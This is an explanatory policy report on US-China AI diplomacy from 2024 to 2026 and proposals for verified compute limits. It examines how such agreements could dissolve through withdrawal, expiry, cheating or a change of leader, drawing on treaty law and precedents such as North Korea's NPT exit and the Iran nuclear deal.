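# How international AI agreements can break down after political change, and what that means for when to act

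## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what has been proposed

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common limits or duties on how they and their companies build and use AI. The United States and China matter most here because their companies build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given time. Some researchers want the two governments to go well beyond the talks they hold today and jointly restrict how fast AI advances. These researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They fear it could escape human control or give one country a decisive advantage over the other. Like other agreements between rivals, a deal to limit AI could break down if one government changed its mind.

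How much a breakdown matters depends on what the two countries agreed to. A promise to talk is easy to make, and little is lost when it ends. But a limit on AI development requires each side to give up something it badly wants for as long as the limit holds, and when it ends, each has to worry about how fast the other can make up the lost time. So far the United States and China have exchanged promises to talk and a few statements of principle. The proposals for real limits come from researchers, and nearly all of them work by restricting computing power.

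### Compute, and how one government could check on another

Developers train an AI model by having specialised chips carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large body of data. This computing power, called compute, comes mostly from chips in large datacentres, and developers also need it to run the model after training. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, and by 2025 the largest runs had passed 10²⁶.

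Compute is a better target for limits than AI's other inputs, such as data, skilled researchers and good algorithms, because a rival can see it. An algorithm fits in an email and a finished model fits on a few hard drives, but a datacentre with 100,000 leading chips is much harder to hide. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 70 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to detect, measure and withhold than the other inputs,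 and that few companies produce it.

A limit on operations also translates fairly directly into a number of chips. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would take one chip about 2.5 billion seconds, or 80 years. A thousand chips would finish it in a month, while sixteen would need five years. An inspector who can account for every group of more than a dozen or so chips can therefore be fairly confident, without reading any code, that nobody is about to complete a banned run.

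Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for, and from outside, a datacentre that serves a chatbot to the public looks much like one that is training the chatbot's successor. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems every year. A chip's users can also be in a different country from the chip. The United States has run into this problem with its export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten access to chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

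Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. For compute, the parties would have to find out where the chips are and what they are doing. Satellites, sales records, electricity use and on-site counts by inspectors all help to locate chips. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors could log the work they do, or remove the fast cables between racks so that the machines can still serve users but cannot easily train a large model together. Rival governments have never done this in each other's datacentres, and companies would have good reason to fear for their trade secrets.

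### The official record from 2024 to 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls on chips lifted. This is an American analyst's account, and a Chinese delegate might well describe the talks differently, but it suggests that China's demand for more compute was already central to the relationship. Singer calls the possible trade "chips for safety" and thinks Washington was right to reject it in 2024 and should do so again.

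Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appeared in the summaries that each government published after the meeting. There was no signed text, so Werbach (2025) overstates the commitment in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* by writing that the two leaders signed an agreement. The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and it did not cover the development of AI.

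President Donald Trump took office again in January 2025 and reversed much of Joe Biden's AI policy. His administration treated AI as a race that America could and should win. Werbach contrasts this with Biden's view of a race that a country could lead but perhaps never finish. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China nevertheless agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

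Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that, since Geneva, American models had found security flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to do the same before long. Chinese researchers were also taking extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. Singer wanted narrow talks about how to test models, with each side holding back anything that would help the other build weapons or steal data. The former US officials in Chow's article had a more self-interested reason for talks, which was to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, and a government can want that without wanting any limit on AI.

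The first session took place in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Those consultations also covered tariff cuts and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On its final day, 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people had likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

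The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The phrase is misleading because the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general, and neither side has agreed to anything about superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that outperforms human experts. In Chinese state media, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) briefly confirmed the dialogue and the channel but used the term "AI" throughout.

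Most of the practical details of the channel were missing. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations for its post *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). They said that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The post argued that the channel could not remain a verbal understanding, and that the governments needed to settle which events they must report, how quickly, with what information,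 and what would happen if one of them failed to report. The two sides also had no common definition of a "major risk", which they would need before they could settle the rest.

The channel still has some value. A hotline requires very little of either side, so a new leader has little reason to abolish it. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than the personal diplomacy of two leaders. The report also describes plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit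 of talking* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement".

The United States, at least, showed little interest in strong joint action on AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the summit, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described modest hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected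 the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session of the AI dialogue or any result from one. In a Caixin opinion column on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri called the two governments' agreement to hold a dialogue a good first step. The caption above the column still listed the next round as due in November. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, since an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

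Shenzhen did produce at least an American description of a new statement on military AI. Bessent told the television network CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. His wording was loose. In AsiaOne's report of the interview, he spoke at one point of "any military decisions", at another of "major military actions", and finally of a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general approved an operation in which an AI system then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the narrowest version but break the broadest.

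The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A fuller text may exist in private, but on the public evidence, the two governments may disagree about what they agreed to. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke at the same gathering against global regulation that could constrain AI.

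The United States and China have no treaty on AI, and none of these commitments is legally binding or limits compute. The nuclear statement, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding come with no inspections or penalties, and a government that changed its mind could abandon them without formally withdrawing. The only substantial restriction on compute between the two countries is the American export controls on China, which the United States can tighten or loosen alone. Under those rules, the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

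The AI talks also depend on a relationship that the leaders renew a few months at a time. At the September summit they extended their trade truce by two months. The truce's future and a set of tariff cuts now appear to depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could strain the détente. Because the first AI session took place inside the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs could plausibly end the AI talks too, even if neither side had changed its mind about AI.

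### Three proposals for an actual limit

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement that is the strictest of the three proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about three times what GPT-3 took and a twentieth of the estimates for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed but monitored. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster just under that size would need about five years to reach the banned level. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder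 to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable systems within the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. The ban has no fixed end date and would last until developers could go further without catastrophic risk. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that depicts one. Under Plan A, the United States and China would make a verified agreement, place AI chips under joint control, and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI would keep advancing, but slowly. The group calls the alternative, a full international shutdown of frontier development,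 Plan S. Joint control goes much further than inspection. An inspector can report that a government has started a forbidden training run, whereas a government that shares control of the chips can try to stop the run from starting. But each side would also have to give its rival partial control of machines that its economy and army may come to rely on. The timetable is just as demanding. The two governments have lately been extending their trade truce by two months, while an agreement lasting from 2026 to 2040 would have to survive US presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036.

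Lennart Finke's proposal, also from July 2026, would limit compute and relax the limit according to a plan. MIRI's draft keeps its limit in place until the danger has passed, so countries give up more by staying in as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve, and the gap widens between the AI they have and the AI they could build. A planned relaxation reduces that pressure to leave. Each party can expect to be allowed more compute later if the agreement survives, which gives it a reason to stay, and the parties have less unused computing power to switch on all at once if the agreement fails. But relaxing the limit also brings dangerous capabilities closer. If safety research falls behind the plan, the parties have to renegotiate to keep the limit tight, and a government that is already tired of the agreement could refuse and let the limit rise.

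## The ways an agreement can end

If the United States and China agreed to limit compute, their agreement could later break down, either by dissolving or by becoming impaired. An agreement has dissolved once it has formally ended, through withdrawal, termination or expiry. It is impaired if it still exists on paper but no longer restrains the parties much. Some breakdowns come with far more warning than others. A government that announces it will leave in a year gives its rival a year to prepare, while one that secretly trains a forbidden model gives no warning.

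### Leaving, lapsing and cheating

A party withdraws when it uses a right to leave, which treaties usually set out in an exit clause. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), calls such a clause "a lawful, public mechanism". The other parties do not have to consent. One withdrawal ends a two-party agreement, but a larger agreement can continue, as the Paris Agreement on climate change did after the United States left. An AI agreement with a hundred members could formally survive an American or Chinese withdrawal too, but the remaining members would be holding back while one of the two leading developers went ahead.

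An agreement with an end date expires on that date unless the parties renew it, so a government that wants out only has to refuse an extension. A party can also suspend an agreement, which means it stops carrying out its obligations but does not leave. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Even a six-month suspension could do lasting damage to an AI agreement, because a model that a company trains during that time still exists afterward.

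A party can also terminate an agreement because the other side has seriously violated it, but it first has to discover the violation. Secret cheating can go on for years while an agreement appears to be working. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, while running a large secret programme to make them. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The damage from cheating depends on its scale. A few hundred hidden chips would leave a compute limit mostly intact, but a secret project to build superintelligence would defeat the limit's purpose.

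Impairment often happens openly, when governments miss deadlines, turn inspectors away or ignore the limits without withdrawing. The parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, as Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Only the United States has ever left the agreement, so counting withdrawals alone would make it look much healthier than it is.

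### What treaty law allows

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the default rules for ending treaties. China is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. Under article 54, a treaty can end in whatever way its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision for withdrawal, article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

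Article 60 applies only to a "material breach", which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on chip inventories would probably not qualify, while a training run far above the limit would. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may terminate or suspend the agreement, in whole or in part. The rule is stricter for treaties with many members, such as the coalition that MIRI proposes. If China cheated, the other members could terminate only by unanimous agreement. The United States could still suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a secret race to superintelligence surely would.

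Article 62 lets a party leave because circumstances have changed, but only under narrow conditions. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must transform the obligations that remain. A party cannot rely on a change that its own violation caused. Finke suggests that article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But anyone negotiating a compute limit today would discuss that possibility at length, so it would be hard to call it unforeseen later. Faster AI progress would also be hard to call unforeseen, since fear of it would be the main reason for signing.

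These rules are also slow. Except in cases of special urgency, a party that relies on article 60 or 62 must notify the others and wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects and they find no solution within another twelve months, any of them can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

### North Korea's two notices

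Many arms control treaties avoid these difficulties by including their own exit clause, usually in almost the same words. Under article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events were. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that each party makes this decision for itself. Customary law arguably requires it to do so in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for checking whether it has. In practice, the clause lets a government leave after the notice period for any reason it is willing to state in public.

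North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it gave notice in March 1993, it complained of a threatening military exercise and a lack of objectivity among inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005). The agency had authorised the inspectors to look beyond the sites that North Korea had declared. After talks with the United States, North Korea stopped the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and owed the other parties only that last day.

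Accounts differ on when, or whether, North Korea left the treaty. North Korea says it left on 11 January 2003. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, describes a "generally held view" that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement, though the treaty's members have never formally declared this. Japan said that April that North Korea was still a party because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Kirgis notes that the treaty words the notice period as a promise, not as a condition for a valid exit, so a withdrawal without proper notice might still count, and North Korea would only owe compensation to any state that could show harm.

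North Korea's own argument looks the weakest. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a withdrawal notice before it takes effect but does not provide for suspending one and resuming it years later. The argument would also defeat the purpose of the notice period, which was to give the Security Council a chance to respond to a dangerous withdrawal, as Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal*. In 2003 it would have left the Council a single day. If the argument were right, any government could give notice, suspend it with one day left, and from then on be able to leave on a day's notice. Negotiators of an AI agreement could prevent this with one sentence requiring a party that halts its withdrawal to begin a new, full notice period if it later decides to leave.

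The legal dispute had little effect on events. The United States and others sought a Security Council statement as the April date approached, but China and Russia blocked it, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons. When the other members of the NPT met in May 2026, North Korea was still telling them that the treaty did not bind it, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

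Lawyers disagree about when North Korea's membership dissolved, but the date when the treaty stopped restraining it is much clearer. North Korea had expelled the inspectors some weeks before the January announcement, and from then on nobody could check what it did with its nuclear material. By the definitions above, its commitment was already badly impaired while it was still undisputedly a member. For a compute limit too, the day inspectors lose access to the datacentres would matter more than the day a withdrawal takes legal effect.

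### Who can take the United States out

A US president can make an international commitment in several forms. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement doesn't need that vote. The president makes it alone or Congress authorises it by ordinary law, and it binds the country under international law just as a treaty does. A political commitment, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and AI, has no legal force. Most American commitments are executive agreements or political commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

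A political commitment is the easiest kind of agreement to abandon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017), there was no apparent legal bar to a president leaving the Iran nuclear deal, provided the Obama administration was right to treat it as a political commitment. If a president made an executive agreement alone, that president or a successor can also end it without Congress, though international law still requires the United States to respect any notice period in the text.

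Treaties are harder to classify because the Constitution sets out how the country enters them but not how it leaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) reports that presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together in the nineteenth century. During the twentieth, presidents increasingly acted alone, and courts declined to stop them. Senator Barry Goldwater sued after President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who holds the power to end treaties.

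Congress has tried to regain some control. In 2019 it passed a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to conduct unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. The Trump administration notified the other parties in 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department then argued that the power to leave treaties belongs to the president alone and that Congress cannot restrict it. In 2023 Congress went further and banned presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of the Senate or an act of Congress. It had never before prohibited a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty. Nobody has tested the ban in court, and a challenger might struggle to show the kind of personal harm that American courts require to hear a case.

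The most recent example is the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. Donald Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave it. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) expect the withdrawal to stand because Congress has not objected and the courts avoid the question. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues against the usual practice in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*. He thinks Congress should take part in ending agreements it helped to make, and even political ones like the Iran deal. Courts have not adopted that view.

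A president would need 67 votes in a full Senate to bring an AI treaty into force, but a later president could probably withdraw without the Senate's consent. The Senate vote would therefore protect the agreement less than it appears to. A law like the NATO withdrawal ban would make leaving legally riskier, but it could not make a hostile administration carry out inspections diligently, and impairment would remain possible. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and end treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision in practice.

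### The exit terms in two AI proposals

MIRI's draft agreement and Finke's proposal both borrow the "extraordinary events" clause, but they differ greatly on how long the agreement should last and how quickly a party could leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice period | Further duties of a party that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Give up or disable its larger AI chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment |
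| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months | None specified |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unlimited since 1995 | 3 months | Explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | None comparable to MIRI's |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 12 months, after a 3-year wait | None |

The MIRI draft is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. During the twelve months, the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable every chip cluster large enough to fall under the draft's monitoring rules, including those that serve existing chatbots to the public. A government that left would therefore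 lose nearly all its AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues found no comparable requirement in earlier treaties.

A government would most likely leave because it wanted to build the forbidden AI, so it would not dismantle its datacentres when it left. Under the draft, a former member remains open to "protective actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on AI hardware. But the Vienna Convention does not allow a treaty to impose obligations on an outside state without its consent, so the coalition would need another legal basis for attacking a country that had left. The basis given in the draft is self-defence, including pre-emptive action, which many states would dispute. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build and give North Korea as an example. They also mention physical safeguards, such as switches that would let each side disable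 the other's chips.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party that wants to leave in the fifth year can refuse to agree, without having to claim that anything extraordinary has happened.

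The four-month notice period comes from datacentre construction times. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a datacentre for them. The members need to be free of the limit before this outsider can overtake them. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt datacentre is twelve months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four. So if a member gives notice on the day construction starts, the limit stops binding it at about the time the outsider could switch on its machines. Any delay in noticing the construction leaves the member less time, and Finke acknowledges that faster building methods would too.

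A four-month notice period is short for a treaty. Around seven in ten of the 86 international agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) had a longer one, though the NPT's is slightly shorter, at three months. Comparison with treaties in general is of limited use, because the right length depends on how much can happen during the notice period, which differs greatly between a fisheries agreement and an AI agreement.

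The two proposals have such different notice periods partly because they address different threats. In Finke's example, the threat is an outsider, and a long notice period would keep members bound by the agreement while the outsider caught up. MIRI's coalition would respond to an outsider with sanctions or force, so its members would have less need to leave quickly. The greater danger for MIRI is that one member leaves to race and the others follow. A long notice period gives the other members time to persuade that member to stay or to prepare a response.

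In a deal between the United States and China, a member that leaves is at least as serious a threat as an outsider, and neither country would have to build anything before starting a large training run. A datacentre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, by the arithmetic used earlier. Finke's terms would give the other side four months' warning before the run began, plus the month it took, if the leaving government obeyed the limit until its notice expired. A US president who took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice that day would be free of the limit on 20 May 2029 under Finke's terms and on 20 January 2030 under MIRI's.

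### Easy exits and fixed end dates

An exit clause makes an agreement less risky to join. Without one, a government has to trust that neither its rival nor the technology will change in a way that makes the limit intolerable. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the reasoning, drawing on Koremenos and Nau. A right to leave insures a state against other members leaving or circumstances changing, and a long notice period reassures it that the others cannot leave suddenly to exploit its restraint. On this view, the best design combines a clear right to leave with a long notice period. Finke adds that a government that sees no lawful way out is more likely to cheat.

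There is little direct evidence for this. Exit clauses are common in treaties, but that does not show that they bring in members who would otherwise stay out, because negotiators may add them exactly where they expect governments to be reluctant. Governments seldom use the clauses, which is somewhat stronger evidence. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the main treaties protecting the ozone layer, and only North Korea has left the NPT. However, most members of these treaties had little wish to do what the treaties forbid. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer comparison, because the United States and China both badly want advanced AI. That treaty restricted missile defences that the United States had come to want, and the United States used the exit clause to withdraw.

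A notice period can help if the government changes its mind, or voters replace it, before the period ends. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another twelve months. The exit took effect in November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden rejoined, and the country was outside for only 107 days. Huikuri (2023) uses this case to show why exit rules matter. The delay did much more to keep the United States in the agreement than to keep it complying, because Trump had said in 2017 that the country would immediately stop implementing the agreement. By Trump's second term the three-year wait had passed, so the next exit took only a year.

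Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had signed, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1922 agreement that limited battleships. That treaty is an odd precedent for having no exit, because any party could end it as early as 1936 without giving a reason, provided it gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934.

The Washington treaty is better evidence of what happens when everybody expects an agreement to end. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on the Yamato class, battleships far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The treaty did not restrict design work, and a shipyard laid down the first of these ships in 1937, within a year of the treaty's end. A limit on training runs would leave a similar gap. As the end date approached, companies could lawfully stockpile chips, build datacentres, collect data and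 test their methods on small models, then start their largest runs the day the limit ended. Finke expects developers to do this if they are confident that the parties will not renew, and notes that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make enforcement harder. The end date would also give lobbyists on every side an obvious time to press their governments.

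A fixed term still has advantages: everyone can tell when it has ended, governments have accepted such terms before, and a five-year commitment is easier to make than a permanent one. An agreement of unlimited duration has the same problem once a country gives notice, because it then has an end date. With twelve months' notice, the leaving country's companies would have a year to prepare, and the other side's companies would demand permission to do the same. The requirement in MIRI's draft to dismantle the chips is meant to stop the leaving country from using the year this way, so the draft depends heavily on whether the remaining members could enforce that requirement.

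## How elections and new leaders end agreements

Countries often leave an agreement under a different leader from the one who joined it. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Donald Trump withdrew from both. Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and George W. Bush ended it. Elections don't fully explain this pattern, because a new leader sometimes ends an agreement that was already failing, and some agreements have lasted for years under a president who had campaigned against them.

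### Why a successor can leave cheaply

Suppose a US president signs a deal with China to limit compute. The president takes the credit and can explain privately to allies in Congress why the concessions were worth making. The opposition party gets no credit, may never have seen the intelligence behind the decision, and can win votes by saying the deal gave away too much. If it wins the White House, the new president will have promised China nothing and will owe the job to voters who never liked the deal. Leaving may even fulfil a campaign promise. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) argues similarly that bringing troops home from a war does less political damage to a new leader than to the leader who sent them.

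American law is a weak barrier to leaving an agreement, since a president can probably withdraw from even a treaty without the Senate. The remaining barrier is how other countries would react. Finke expects reputation to be the main thing that holds great powers to an AI agreement, unless they can physically shut down each other's chips. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studied 222 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. In the seven years after an exit, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that had left. Countries outside the treaty did not react in the same way. The effect was larger after prominent exits, and it spread to agreements on other subjects after exits from security and economic treaties.

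A loss of that size would matter little to a president who serves for four years, and later presidents would bear much of it. But Schmidt studied treaties in which the remaining members stay bound when one leaves. If the United States left a compute deal with China, China would be free to race, and fear of that would probably restrain a new president much more than fear for America's reputation.

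Before signing an agreement, a government can foresee that its partner might leave early. Mattes (2023) explains in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* that cooperation requires sacrifices at the start, and a government makes them only if it expects the benefits to last long enough to outweigh them. Suppose a compute deal signed in January 2027 would immediately set China back 10 units, in cancelled datacentres and exposed secrets, and then bring it 2 units for every year the deal lasted. China would come out 10 units ahead if the deal lasted ten years, but 6 units behind if a new US president ended it after two. With these numbers, Chinese leaders should refuse the deal if they put the chance of the early exit above about 62%.

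A government with milder doubts can offer less, spread its concessions over time, or sign and hedge by keeping its chip engineers employed and its building sites ready. But the other side may notice. If American inspectors found Chinese companies preparing for the agreement to end, they would struggle to tell whether this was a precaution or a plan to leave, and opponents in Washington would call it proof of bad faith. The two governments already hedge in their wider relationship. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes them as using their trade truce to gain time while the United States tries to do without Chinese rare earths and China tries to do without American technology.

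Foreign doubts about the United States also persist from one administration to the next. Peace Research Center Prague's *U.S. domestic politics, particularly polarization, shapes foreign nuclear credibility* summarises survey research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that polarisation among the American public lowers trust in the US whichever party is in power.

### The Iran nuclear deal

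In March 2015, while Iran was negotiating a nuclear deal with the Obama administration, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a later president could easily reverse any agreement. Iran reached a deal anyway that July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to accept close inspection by the IAEA. In return, it got relief from American, European and UN sanctions.

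Obama made the Iran nuclear deal as an unsigned political commitment because the Senate would have rejected a treaty. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, reports that many in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support the deal. But the 2016 presidential primaries were approaching, so Republicans in Congress had more to gain by attacking it, and none of them voted for it.

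Iran then kept its side of the deal, except that it slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected the excess. Inspectors repeatedly found that it was respecting the limits on uranium. Trump still withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. The next day the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Trump objected to the deal's terms, which did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad and let important limits expire after ten or fifteen years.

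The election almost certainly caused this exit. Hillary Clinton, who lost to Trump in 2016, supported the deal, and no new Iranian violation or technology had made it less useful to the United States. Trump still took more than fifteen months to leave. His first secretaries of state and defence advised him to stay, and his administration twice certified that Iran was complying before he changed course. A new leader who wants to leave may still need to find advisers who agree.

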